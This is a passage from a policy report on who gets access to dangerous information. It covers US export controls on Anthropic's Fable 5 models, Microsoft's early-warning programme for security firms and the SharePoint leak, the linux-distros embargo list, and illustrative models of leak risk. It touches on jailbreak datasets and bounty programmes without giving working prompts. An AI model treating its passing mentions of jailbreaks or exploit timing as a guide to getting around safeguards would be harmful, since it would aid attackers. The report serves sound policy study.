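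On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on how to release future models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic started restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

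None of these promises involved checking users' nationality. It is also unclear what changed between 12 June and 26 June to satisfy the government. The Next Web (2026) reported after the partial release that Anthropic's steps to address the jailbreak concerns were still unknown.

The procedure also gave Anthropic fewer protections than an ordinary licence applicant gets. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. The government has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but had never used one against all foreigners. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter. A private letter is quick, which matters if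 a model is helping attackers, but it gives other developers no standard to follow. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies were being issued in private letters to single companies.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's order also depended on a doubtful reading of the law. Anthropic's customers use the models on its servers and never receive the weights or the source code, so Anthropic may not have exported anything to them.

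Export-control law fits the model weights better, since they are what Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the actual technology. But a rule covering only the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary users. He points out that this might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

For users inside the United States, Commerce had to argue that letting a foreigner question the model releases its technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt this. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the bureau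 doesn't treat that possibility as a release.

Commerce would probably cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The risk of distillation is a serious reason to limit bulk use, which a company can do by monitoring accounts, but it's a weaker reason to treat one question from a Canadian lawyer as a transfer of the model.

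The object code comparison doesn't help users abroad as much, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. For those users, Commerce's own earlier advice undercuts its position. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, but together with the three opinions it makes the government's position hard to defend.

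Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer might be controlled technology, for example if it contained information needed to develop hacking tools that the regulations cover. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out a broader case for the government, noting that export law has always covered intangible technology. Either argument could support blocking dangerous answers. But the order covered the whole model, including its help with recipes and homework, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Whether it could do so depends on the unpublished evidence about the jailbreak.

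The legal authority cited in the letter was also an odd match for its scope. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

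A court could have settled some of this, but Lutnick withdrew the order while a lawsuit against it was pending. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, had sued the government on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

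### What nationality predicts

A nationality rule can be justified by the risk that a foreign government will pressure a researcher, without assuming that the researcher is disloyal. Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in Beijing may find it hard to refuse a request, however much they dislike the government. They could have an excellent record and an honest research plan and still come under pressure a year after getting access. The other checks a gatekeeper can make in advance don't predict such pressure well.

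But the American rule doesn't follow this reasoning closely. When a Chinese engineer gets a green card, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, even though officials in Beijing can still put the same pressure on the engineer's parents. A student who fled that government but hasn't yet received asylum remains a foreign person under the rule. The June order followed the reasoning even less closely, because it treated a nurse in Manchester the same as an officer in a hostile intelligence service.

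The rule also misses people with other motives. A US citizen who needs money or has a grudge can receive controlled technology without a licence, and Roth was a US citizen when he broke the law. The most worrying recipient of correct instructions for making a toxin may be a lone attacker of any nationality. Nationality is more relevant to findings like the December cryptography results, because a foreign intelligence service is the most likely to have both the skill to use them and the patience to steal them.

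One advantage of the rule is that it doesn't require an employer. An independent researcher who is a US citizen or permanent resident may receive export-controlled technology just as a professor at MIT may, though nobody is obliged to share it. An equally capable independent researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw may need a licence and has no institution to apply for one on their behalf.

Nationality rules can also drive away the people a country wants to keep. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies would return to China. Rozenshtein worried that lasting controls would make it very difficult for those companies to hire from abroad. Both made their forecasts within days of the order, and 18 days was too short to test them. But a researcher who leaves takes years of knowledge along, and a licence requirement can't prevent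 that.

A narrower rule, based on what a government can legally demand of the recipient, could avoid some of these mistakes. Microsoft's country rule moves in this direction by limiting what it shares with security companies that must report software flaws to their governments. For individuals, a gatekeeper could require closer review only when a hostile state would want the artifact and has real power over the applicant, and could offer hosted access during the review. This would take more work than checking passports, and some applicants would resent questions about their families, but it would let the nurse in Manchester keep using Fable 5.

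## Software flaws shared before the patch: Microsoft's partners and the Linux distributors

When a software company releases a patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. People who install the patch late are then in more danger than before. Some software makers therefore warn selected defenders in advance under an embargo, an agreed period during which they keep the flaw secret. Microsoft warns security companies through its Active Protections Program (MAPP). Linux distributors, who package the Linux kernel and other free software into complete operating systems, warn each other through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Both groups share dangerous information routinely and usually have to keep it secret for only a few hours or days.

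### What Microsoft's partners receive

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. It started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 so that security companies could have their antivirus and intrusion-blocking software ready by then. According to Microsoft, partners receive technical details of the flaws and occasionally a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw can be used in an attack.

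To join Microsoft's partner program, an organization must sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. It must sign an NDA, show that it can keep Microsoft's data secret, and declare any duty to report flaws to third parties. It must also write its own protections instead of relying on another supplier's. Companies that sell attack tools cannot join, even if their customers use those tools to test their own defences. Partners report to Microsoft 10 and 30 days after each release, and Microsoft can suspend or expel those that contribute too little.

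| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners that must report flaws under their country's laws, and some or all new partners |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such a duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners without such a duty that share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners without such a duty that test Microsoft's guidance |

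Microsoft's page is inconsistent about newcomers. One passage starts all of them at Entry, and another starts those without a reporting duty at Entry+.

Some press accounts give a longer lead time. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the first notice goes out two weeks before the patches, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. He may be describing the Validate tier, since testers have to see the guidance before anyone else.

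Independent researchers cannot join MAPP, and neither can volunteer projects that give away their antivirus software. This exclusion does less harm than most of the others in this report, because a day's notice is of little use to people who can't send new protections to customers. Incident response teams that don't qualify can join a separate programme, MAPP for Responders, which gives them lists of malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of genuine Microsoft files, but no early notice of flaws.

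### Hangzhou DPtech

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognized in it the data packet from his own report. The packet served as an accidental watermark, showing that the code came from his report and not from somebody who had studied the patch, though it couldn't show which recipient had leaked it.

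Microsoft accused one of its partners, the Chinese network security company Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, of breaking its NDA, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that Microsoft expelled the company. The expulsion kept DPtech from leaking anything else but did not protect people who had not yet installed the patch.

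Claims Journal reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Hackers used the flaws in a worldwide campaign that Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group it calls Hafnium.

### The SharePoint attacks

The most damaging case involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing and managing documents. The flaws affected organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, but not those that used the online version.

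- In May 2025, a researcher from the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a Vietnamese telecommunications company, demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro. He won $100,000, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025).
- On 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, Microsoft notified MAPP partners. These dates come from Childs, as reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.
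- Also on 7 July, the security company Check Point saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, aimed at a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. Microsoft, too, dates the first attacks to as early as 7 July, as The Hacker News' *Ongoing SharePoint Exploits* (2025) reports.
- On 8 July, Microsoft released patches, which turned out to be incomplete.
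- On 18 July, researchers at Eye Security spotted large-scale attacks, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).
- On 19 July, Microsoft publicly warned its customers. Three days later, Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) named three groups behind the attacks, all of them based in China.

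The attackers eventually broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons.

Timing is the main public evidence for a leak. The three notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patches. The last two match the five-day and 24-hour tiers in Microsoft's earlier rules, so partners at every level had probably heard about the flaws by the day the attacks began. If a partner first heard on 7 July, the leak and the attack would both have had to happen within hours, so any leak by a partner more likely followed one of the earlier notices.

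Childs believes that a leak from MAPP helped the attackers. He is well informed but not neutral, because his employer ran the contest and so also knew about the flaws before the public did.

Attackers could also have worked out the attack themselves. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers* quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, who pointed out that the researcher Soroush Dalili had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini. Independent work of this kind could easily explain the wave that began on 18 July. It explains the attempts on 7 July less well, because neither the patches nor the technical details were public then, but a skilled state team might still have found the same flaws on its own, as often happens.

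Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. Claims Journal reports that Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy would not discuss the findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Nobody has publicly shown that a MAPP partner was responsible.

Even a proven leak would not explain all of the damage. There were few known attempts before the patch, and the mass attacks came ten days after Microsoft released an incomplete fix. A complete patch might have protected most of the 400 victims, whether or not someone broke an NDA.

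### Descriptions without exploit code

Soon after the attacks, Microsoft cut back what it shares with partners in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government. These partners are now limited to the Entry tier and get a general written description of each flaw but no proof-of-concept code. Cuddy said at the time that the description would arrive with the patches, but under the current rules Microsoft promises it six hours earlier. Chinese partners, of which there were at least a dozen, had previously received at least 24 hours' notice.

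A 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers who find a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. A partner with five days' notice would have to report the flaw at least three days before the patch came out. With six or 24 hours' notice, the deadline falls after the release, when anyone can study the patch. The deadline alone therefore justifies keeping companies covered by the law out of the five-day tier. Cutting their notice from 24 hours to six makes sense only if Microsoft fears that officials will ask sooner or that somebody will pass the information on informally.

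Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. Under the restriction, Microsoft doesn't have to prove that any particular company is dishonest, and it doesn't check the passports of a partner's employees.

The rule may also mean that Microsoft customers who rely on Chinese security products get protection later than everyone else. A company in another country still gets five days' notice, even if a spy works there or hackers have broken into its network. And withholding exploit code becomes less useful as AI models get better at writing it. Six hours is still not much time to build a reliable attack from a short description, but attackers can do more in that time with AI than they could before.

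### From vendor-sec to linux-distros

Linux distributors need advance notice for a different reason. Dozens of them ship the same programs, so if one releases a fix before the others are ready, it exposes the others' users to attack. For years they coordinated their releases on a private mailing list called vendor-sec.

In March 2011 Marcus Meissner, the SUSE engineer who ran the vendor-sec mailing list, announced that somebody had broken into its server. He thought the intruder had been there since at least 20 January and had probably been reading the list's email. The intruder may have been getting descriptions of unpatched flaws for more than a month, as members sent them. After the announcement the intruder came back and wrecked the server, and Meissner declared the list dead.

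The distributors had gathered their secrets on one machine, and one break-in exposed them. Vetting each other carefully did not protect them, because a break-in does not require a dishonest member. The same could happen to a store of pathogen data.

Alexander Peslyak, a security specialist known online as Solar Designer, set up two mailing lists to replace vendor-sec through his Openwall project. One, linux-distros, is for Linux only, and the other also covers other Unix-like systems. He let some of vendor-sec's members join, according to a message on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The new server encrypts each message separately for every recipient, which makes intercepted email much less useful. Subject lines remain readable, however, and an intruder who controlled the server could still do damage.

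The replacement lists also limit how long a flaw can be kept secret. In 2012 the maximum was 14 days, or up to 19 if a report arrived on a Thursday or Friday, according to oss-security (2012). The current policy, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, sets a flat maximum of 14 days, with less than seven preferred. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix it. They may hold back any exploit code, but the policy encourages them to publish it within the next 30 days.

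### How a distributor gets in

The policy has nine membership criteria, most of which concern what the applicant does. The applicant must maintain a Unix-like operating system with users outside its own organization. It must also have a public record of at least a year of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, because, according to the policy, early notice would be wasted on a slower distributor. A distributor that only repackages another's system must show why early notice would get fixes to its users sooner.

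Members also have to follow the public discussion of flaws, handle encrypted email and help run the list. Someone outside the distributor has to vouch for at least one of the people who will represent it. That person can be a current member or someone who has been active on oss-security for years.

A distribution doesn't need a company behind it to join the list. Volunteers run Gentoo, which is a member, and the list's policy gives Gentoo's internal rules for handling secrets as an example for other members. An independent researcher can't join alone, because membership is for distributions, but a few volunteers who run a distribution can join if they have a good record of fixing flaws.

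Members may share information about a flaw only with colleagues who need to know, and may use it only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. If the information leaks, they must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate how it happened.

Applicants make their case in public on oss-security, and anyone can respond. Peslyak told a distribution called Qlustar that its request was "not unreasonable" but that he doubted membership would significantly benefit its users. He then asked whether anyone else was convinced. Microsoft's earlier rules, by contrast, let it decide on members "in its sole discretion".

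Public applications make conflicts of interest visible, though they do not remove them. When CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, applied to join, Peslyak submitted the application himself although he was affiliated with the company. In the thread on oss-security, a member from Oracle Linux saw no problem and praised the transparency. Neal Gompa, who works on three other distributions, argued that Rocky Linux did not qualify. Outsiders could read both sides, which they cannot do when OpenAI or Microsoft rejects an applicant.

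The criteria for joining the list do not mention nationality. In October 2023 someone from a large Chinese cloud provider asked how to join, and the reply on oss-security (2023) pointed to the same criteria and said the outcome was open. This is fairer than a ban, but members promise to tell nobody outside their team, and a company that has to report flaws to its government may be unable to keep that promise. It is unclear whether China's reporting law covers flaws that a company only hears about from others. The list could follow Microsoft in asking applicants to declare any duty to report flaws to a government.

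### Meltdown and Spectre

Some of the largest embargoes have bypassed both MAPP and linux-distros. In June 2017 a Google researcher told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that let one program read another's secret data. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later, and decided for themselves whom to tell before then.

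Large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had time to prepare, but the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers and network devices, said they were told only in late December 2017. By then outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux and were guessing at the reason. The news came out on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. FreeBSD published its main fix in mid-March, ten weeks after attackers could read about the flaws. Theo de Raadt, who leads the related OpenBSD project, complained that his developers had received no warning.

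Nobody had publicly accused FreeBSD of being careless with secrets. Its developers needed the information, since only they could fix the system, and the project would have done well on most of Openwall's criteria. But it apparently lacked a close commercial relationship with the companies holding the secret. An informal circle like this one can be harder to enter than an affiliation gate, because outsiders do not know there is anything to apply for.

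Intel told the US Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, later complained that Intel had kept the Linux distributors it did tell from talking to each other, so they had to work separately on the same problem.

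The chip makers couldn't have used Openwall's lists, because nobody could have redesigned the affected parts of several operating systems within the lists' 14-day limit. A short maximum embargo works for flaws that people can fix quickly. For flaws that take longer, companies will form private circles unless somebody offers an alternative. The kernel's developers offered one in 2019, with a separate procedure for hardware flaws that allows longer embargoes and uses a written understanding instead of an NDA.

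### Why an expiry date helps

A secret is easier to keep for a short time because people have less time to leak it. Suppose 50 people know about a flaw, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it on any given day. The probability of at least one leak within *d* days is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ᵈ, which is about 3% after a week and 84% after a year. The real daily risk is unknown and surely varies from person to person, but any steady risk grows in the same way.

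An expiry date also makes the rules easier to accept. A researcher who reports a flaw to linux-distros can publish it within two weeks and get the credit, while participants in the private jailbreak programmes may never get permission to publish. Distributors outside the list get the details only days later. Once the details are public, anyone can check whether the fix works and whether the members had a good reason for the delay. Peslyak wrote on oss-security that people misunderstand the lists as "permanently-private rather than temporarily-private".

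All this depends on there being a patch. After a distributor fixes a flaw and its users update, the exploit stops working on their computers. Some danger always remains, because some people update late and some patches fail, as Microsoft's did. But it usually falls quickly enough that defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.

Nobody can protect people from a pathogen in two weeks the way a patch can protect software. A method for making a virus spread more easily could still be dangerous in 20 years, so an embargo on it would have no natural end. The 2012 bird flu papers posed this problem. A vaccine might eventually have reduced the danger, but no one could have said when, and the system for choosing recipients would have had to run for as long as secrecy was needed.

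Jailbreaks are closer to software flaws, but a company often cannot fix them completely. An expiry date would still suit a general description of an attack, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be free to publish, but it would not suit the working prompt. Openwall's policy already separates the description of a flaw from the exploit code in much the same way.

Operators can respond to the cryptography findings of December 2026 with a kind of patch, by replacing the weak algorithms, but that will take years. If the findings affect encryption, messages recorded before the replacement would remain exposed. The people who know about the findings will have to keep them secret for much longer than any linux-distros member has to keep a flaw secret.

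### What AI-found flaws have changed

In 2026 AI tools began finding software flaws faster than many volunteers could handle the reports. The private lists received 91 reports between January and July (Openwall, 2026), up from 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). The figures don't record how the flaws were found, so they can't show how much of the increase came from AI. They probably understate the growth in the number of flaws, because one report can cover many. In March the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, sent four reports covering four flaws, and in October they sent one report covering 24.

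Some of the reports were worthless. The longest embargo of the year, nearly 58 days, was for a supposed flaw in the software that starts Linux computers. The reporter had asked for 90 days of secrecy, and the eventual public notice described the report as "AI slop".

AI weakens the case for an embargo because if one researcher can find a flaw by asking a model to read some code, an attacker with the same tools can too. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested that security flaws found by AI should count as public, in an email quoted by Tarreau (2026) in *Documentation*. The rule appeared in the instructions for Linux 7.1 later that month, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

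The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy now requires anyone who found a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public. The kernel's security team explains that several researchers tend to report such flaws at about the same time, often on the same day. The finder must still withhold the code that triggers the flaw and give it to the developers privately if they ask. The rule extends the previous policy, which let people report a flaw openly if anyone could find it with a common scanning tool.

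Other projects have shortened their embargoes instead:

| Project | Earlier period | Period since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, AI-found flaws | Up to 7 days once a fix is ready, 14 in exceptional cases | None |
| CPANSec, which handles flaws in add-on code for the Perl language | 28 days by default | 14 days by default |
| GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux | 90 days | 30 days |

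CPANSec accepts that attackers can probably find whatever an AI tool has found, but considers immediate publication unfair to volunteer maintainers. It gives authors more time if they ask, though some authors have still objected to the shorter default. GNOME (2026) calls the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who may feel pressed to fix a flaw urgently. These objections are reasonable for small projects, because a Perl module may have only one author, who may be away, while the kernel has many paid developers.

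Some developers have complained about embargoes without abandoning them. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in April that he was "sorely tempted" to stop handling AI-found flaws under embargo. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) pointed to developers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) who seemed to agree. Yet in October OpenStack was still sending reports to Openwall's lists and keeping some of them secret for 13 or 14 days.

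The median embargo on the lists fell only slightly, from 7.01 days (January–July 2025) to 6.73 days (January–October 2026). Openwall's maximum is still 14 days, though members sometimes exceed it. In several cases they agreed on a date within the limit, but nobody posted the details on oss-security until weeks after that date.

Some embargoes have collapsed within hours. In May 2026 members agreed to keep a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days, but it was public in about four hours. A week later they planned to keep another Linux flaw secret for five or six days, and it was public in less than four hours. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes how this can happen. A developer had fixed a flaw in public without mentioning its importance, which a closed group of Linux security engineers knew. Somebody outside the group noticed the change, worked out what it meant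 and made it public. AI should make such discoveries easier, since a model can read every change to a program as it appears.

Releasing fixes without an embargo can leave distributors uninformed. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who wrote the new instructions, said he now often leaves revealing details out of the public record and releases the fix immediately. Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, replied that this also hides important fixes from distributors, who cannot examine every change to every program and miss some fixes without a warning. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026) pointed out that projects will have to report security fixes to the European Union from the end of 2027, and that distributors could follow those reports. Until then, an unlabeled security fix can help an attacker with a good model more than it helps an overworked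 distributor.

The surge has not changed who is admitted. Openwall's criteria do not mention AI, and Microsoft introduced its new tiers because of fears about Chinese reporting law. The more important change may be that companies now also select people before a flaw is found, as Anthropic did when it gave Project Glasswing's partners a model for finding flaws. A distributor on Openwall's list hears about a flaw after somebody has found it, and by then anyone with a comparable model may have found it too.

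## How the gates compare: misuse stopped, people shut out, research lost

Meta, the NIH and the Linux distributors each had to decide whom to trust with dangerous material, but the material varied widely and needed to stay secret for anything from a few days to a lifetime. A check that was good enough for old phone malware could be far too weak for data on how to make a biological virus spread.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, listed in the table below, reduces refusals for approved security staff. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Independent researchers can join the lowest tier by proving their identity and describing their security work, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Only organizations can apply for the two higher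 tiers, which allow authorized attacks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now has a published route for individuals, and Anthropic's route covers newer models than OpenAI's Blue tier.

| Case | Check | Who decides | Number admitted | Copy or hosted | How long the secret must last | Known failures | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | ORCID iD or institutional email, as typed | Research team | Not published | Copy | Until developers block the prompts; longer for correct completions | None known | None, and no second application |
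| Drebin malware | University email or company letter | Research team | 157 institutions | Copy | Hardly matters, since criminals wrote the samples | Possible copies on another site | None described |
| LLaMA | Research affiliation | Meta | Not published | Copy | Until equally good models are open | On 4chan within about a week | None described |
| Private jailbreak bounties | Experience, affiliation, NDA | Developer | Not published | Hosted model, but the finder knows the jailbreak | No end date in Anthropic's terms | None known | None described |
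| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity; for Red, also a business | OpenAI | Not published | Hosted | Until open models catch up | Approved users lost access | Support desk that could not reverse a refusal |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic picks the organizations | Anthropic | About 200 organizations | Hosted | Until open models catch up | None known | None described |
| Cyber Verification Program | Identity or business registration, and security work | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Not published | Hosted | Until open models catch up | Process put off an honest user | New application after seven days |
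| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Never agreed | US officials and journals | 22 people at the WHO meeting | Copy | Possibly decades | Nobody could set up a system | None |
| dbGaP | Senior post, signing official, purpose, country | NIH committees | Over 92,000 requests | Copy | Participants' lifetimes | 63 incidents | New application |
| Deemed exports | Citizenship or permanent residency | Commerce Department | Unknown | Either | As long as the controls last | Employers may turn away people the rules don't cover | 20 days to answer a planned refusal, and 45 days to appeal once it is final |
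| Microsoft's MAPP | Security product, NDA, duty to report flaws | Microsoft | Security companies only | Copy | 6 hours to 5 days | Leak in 2012, blamed on DPtech | None described |
| linux-distros | Record of fast fixes, someone to vouch | List organizers, after public discussion | Distributions only | Copy | 14 days at most | Break-in at its predecessor; embargoes broken within hours | Public debate |

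The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that a gate works. Microsoft could trace the 2012 leak to its programme only because Luigi Auriemma recognized his own data packet, and the NIH learns of misuse mainly from researchers' own reports and whistleblowers. The NIH has published its violations, so a gatekeeper that publishes nothing will look safer.

The gatekeepers are also poor at correcting their mistakes. In most of these cases, a refused applicant can at most try again with the people who refused them.

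### Screening 1,000 applicants

No gatekeeper has published the figures needed to work out how many attackers an affiliation gate stops, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a hazardous artifact: 795 are honest and belong to an institution, 200 are honest and independent, and 5 intend harm. The gate admits 95% of the honest affiliated researchers and 10% of the honest independents, perhaps because a collaborator at a university vouches for them. It also admits 40% of the attackers, some of whom have genuine university accounts.

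The gate stops 3 attackers and lets in 2. It also refuses about 220 honest applicants (40 affiliated researchers and 180 independents), or 73 for each attacker stopped. Independents make up a fifth of the honest applicants but four-fifths of those refused.

| Change to the example | Attackers stopped | Honest people refused | Honest people refused per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 220 | 73 |
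| Gate admits 99% of affiliated researchers | 3 | 188 | 63 |
| Gate admits 50% of independents | 3 | 140 | 47 |
| Gate admits 95% of independents | 3 | 50 | 17 |
| Gate admits 80% of attackers | 1 | 220 | 220 |
| 50 attackers apply instead of 5 | 30 | 220 | 7 |

The number of attackers makes the biggest difference, and gatekeepers know least about it. They have more control over how they treat independent researchers. Admitting half of them instead of a tenth lets in 80 more honest people, while correcting nearly all wrongful rejections of affiliated researchers lets in only 32 more.

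The table makes the looser gates look better than they are, because some attackers would start posing as independents. Suppose admitting half the independents also raised an attacker's chance of getting in from 40% to 60%. The gate would then admit one more attacker along with 80 more honest researchers. That trade is probably good if the artifact is a set of old jailbreaks, but terrible if it is correct instructions for making a toxin.

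A gate also prevents less misuse when the owner hands out copies instead of hosting access, because a single attacker who gets a copy can post it for everyone. If the gate has a 60% chance of stopping each of five attackers, independently of the others, the chance that it stops them all is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With hosted access, each attacker can do only their own share of the damage, so stopping three of the five still prevents a good part of it.

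Repeat applications help attackers too. If the gatekeeper judges each application afresh, someone with a 40% chance each time has a 78% chance of getting in within three tries. This is the best argument for TrustAIRLab's ban on reapplying for JailbreakQR, though letting people correct an incomplete form would be kinder and almost as safe. Letting people reapply after a week is less risky for Anthropic, because it can still cut off someone it should not have admitted.

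### What an attacker could get elsewhere

A gate prevents only the harm an attacker could do with the artifact beyond what they could do with the best substitute. Let *D* be that additional harm for one attacker, and *B* the benefit lost when the gate refuses one honest researcher. In the original example, the gate is worth having if 3*D* is greater than 220*B*, which means one attacker's additional harm would have to exceed the benefit lost by refusing about 73 honest researchers.

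For much attack data, *D* is probably small, because anyone refused a set of malicious-code prompts can download one of the thirteen open collections that Young and Moody reviewed. For a method of making a pandemic virus worse, *D* could be large enough to outweigh refusing almost any number of researchers.

A substitute may be good for one task and poor for another. Two security companies found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding flaws. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that US government testers gave it only 21.4 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing, scored 57.2. So when GLM-5.2 came out in June, an attacker could find many flaws without passing any gate, but would have had much less help exploiting them.

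Mosk also compared the software of 13 large Glasswing members, mainly with that of Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the members' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because fewer of the flaws were already under attack when the members disclosed them.

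This is encouraging, but part of the drop comes from members publishing more flaws. If they publish twice as many and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited falls by half. In Mosk's comparison with other large firms outside China, the number exploited did not change. So the additional disclosures apparently didn't help attackers, but there is no sign that attacks became rarer. The study also can't show how much the restriction contributed, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

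### How many people can hold a copy

If each of *n* recipients independently has the same probability *p* of leaking a file, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 0.5%, the chance of a leak is 5% for 10 recipients, 39% for 100 and 92% for 500.

Real recipients share some of the same risks. If 100 researchers keep the file on ten university servers and the main danger is a break-in, there are closer to ten separate risks than 100, and the chance of a leak is nearer 5%. But a professor who shares the file with six students adds six people who are not on the owner's list.

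The value of *p* is harder to estimate. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar formula and estimates *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. The estimates range from 0.0004% per person per year, for the US surveillance programme PRISM, to 0.02%, for failures at the FBI's forensic laboratory. At the higher rate, 500 people would have about an 11% chance of a leak in a year.

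Grimes chose his figures to make secrets look as easy to keep as possible. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as people who knew. If only 300 knew, the same method gives a leak rate 100 times higher. His cases are also public exposures, while a dangerous dataset could leak through a stolen laptop or a quiet sale to a criminal. A leak rate of 0.5% over the life of a dataset is therefore not absurd, but nobody has measured it.

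The formula suggests that owners should consider how people store an artifact as carefully as who gets it. An owner who wants to keep the chance of a leak to 5% can give out ten copies if *p* is 0.5%. If better security cut *p* to 0.05%, the owner could give out about 100.

### The case for affiliation

Institutions can punish their members. Bryan Pesta, for example, lost a tenured job after misusing NIH data. A researcher who knows that a complaint could end their career has a reason to follow the data use agreement.

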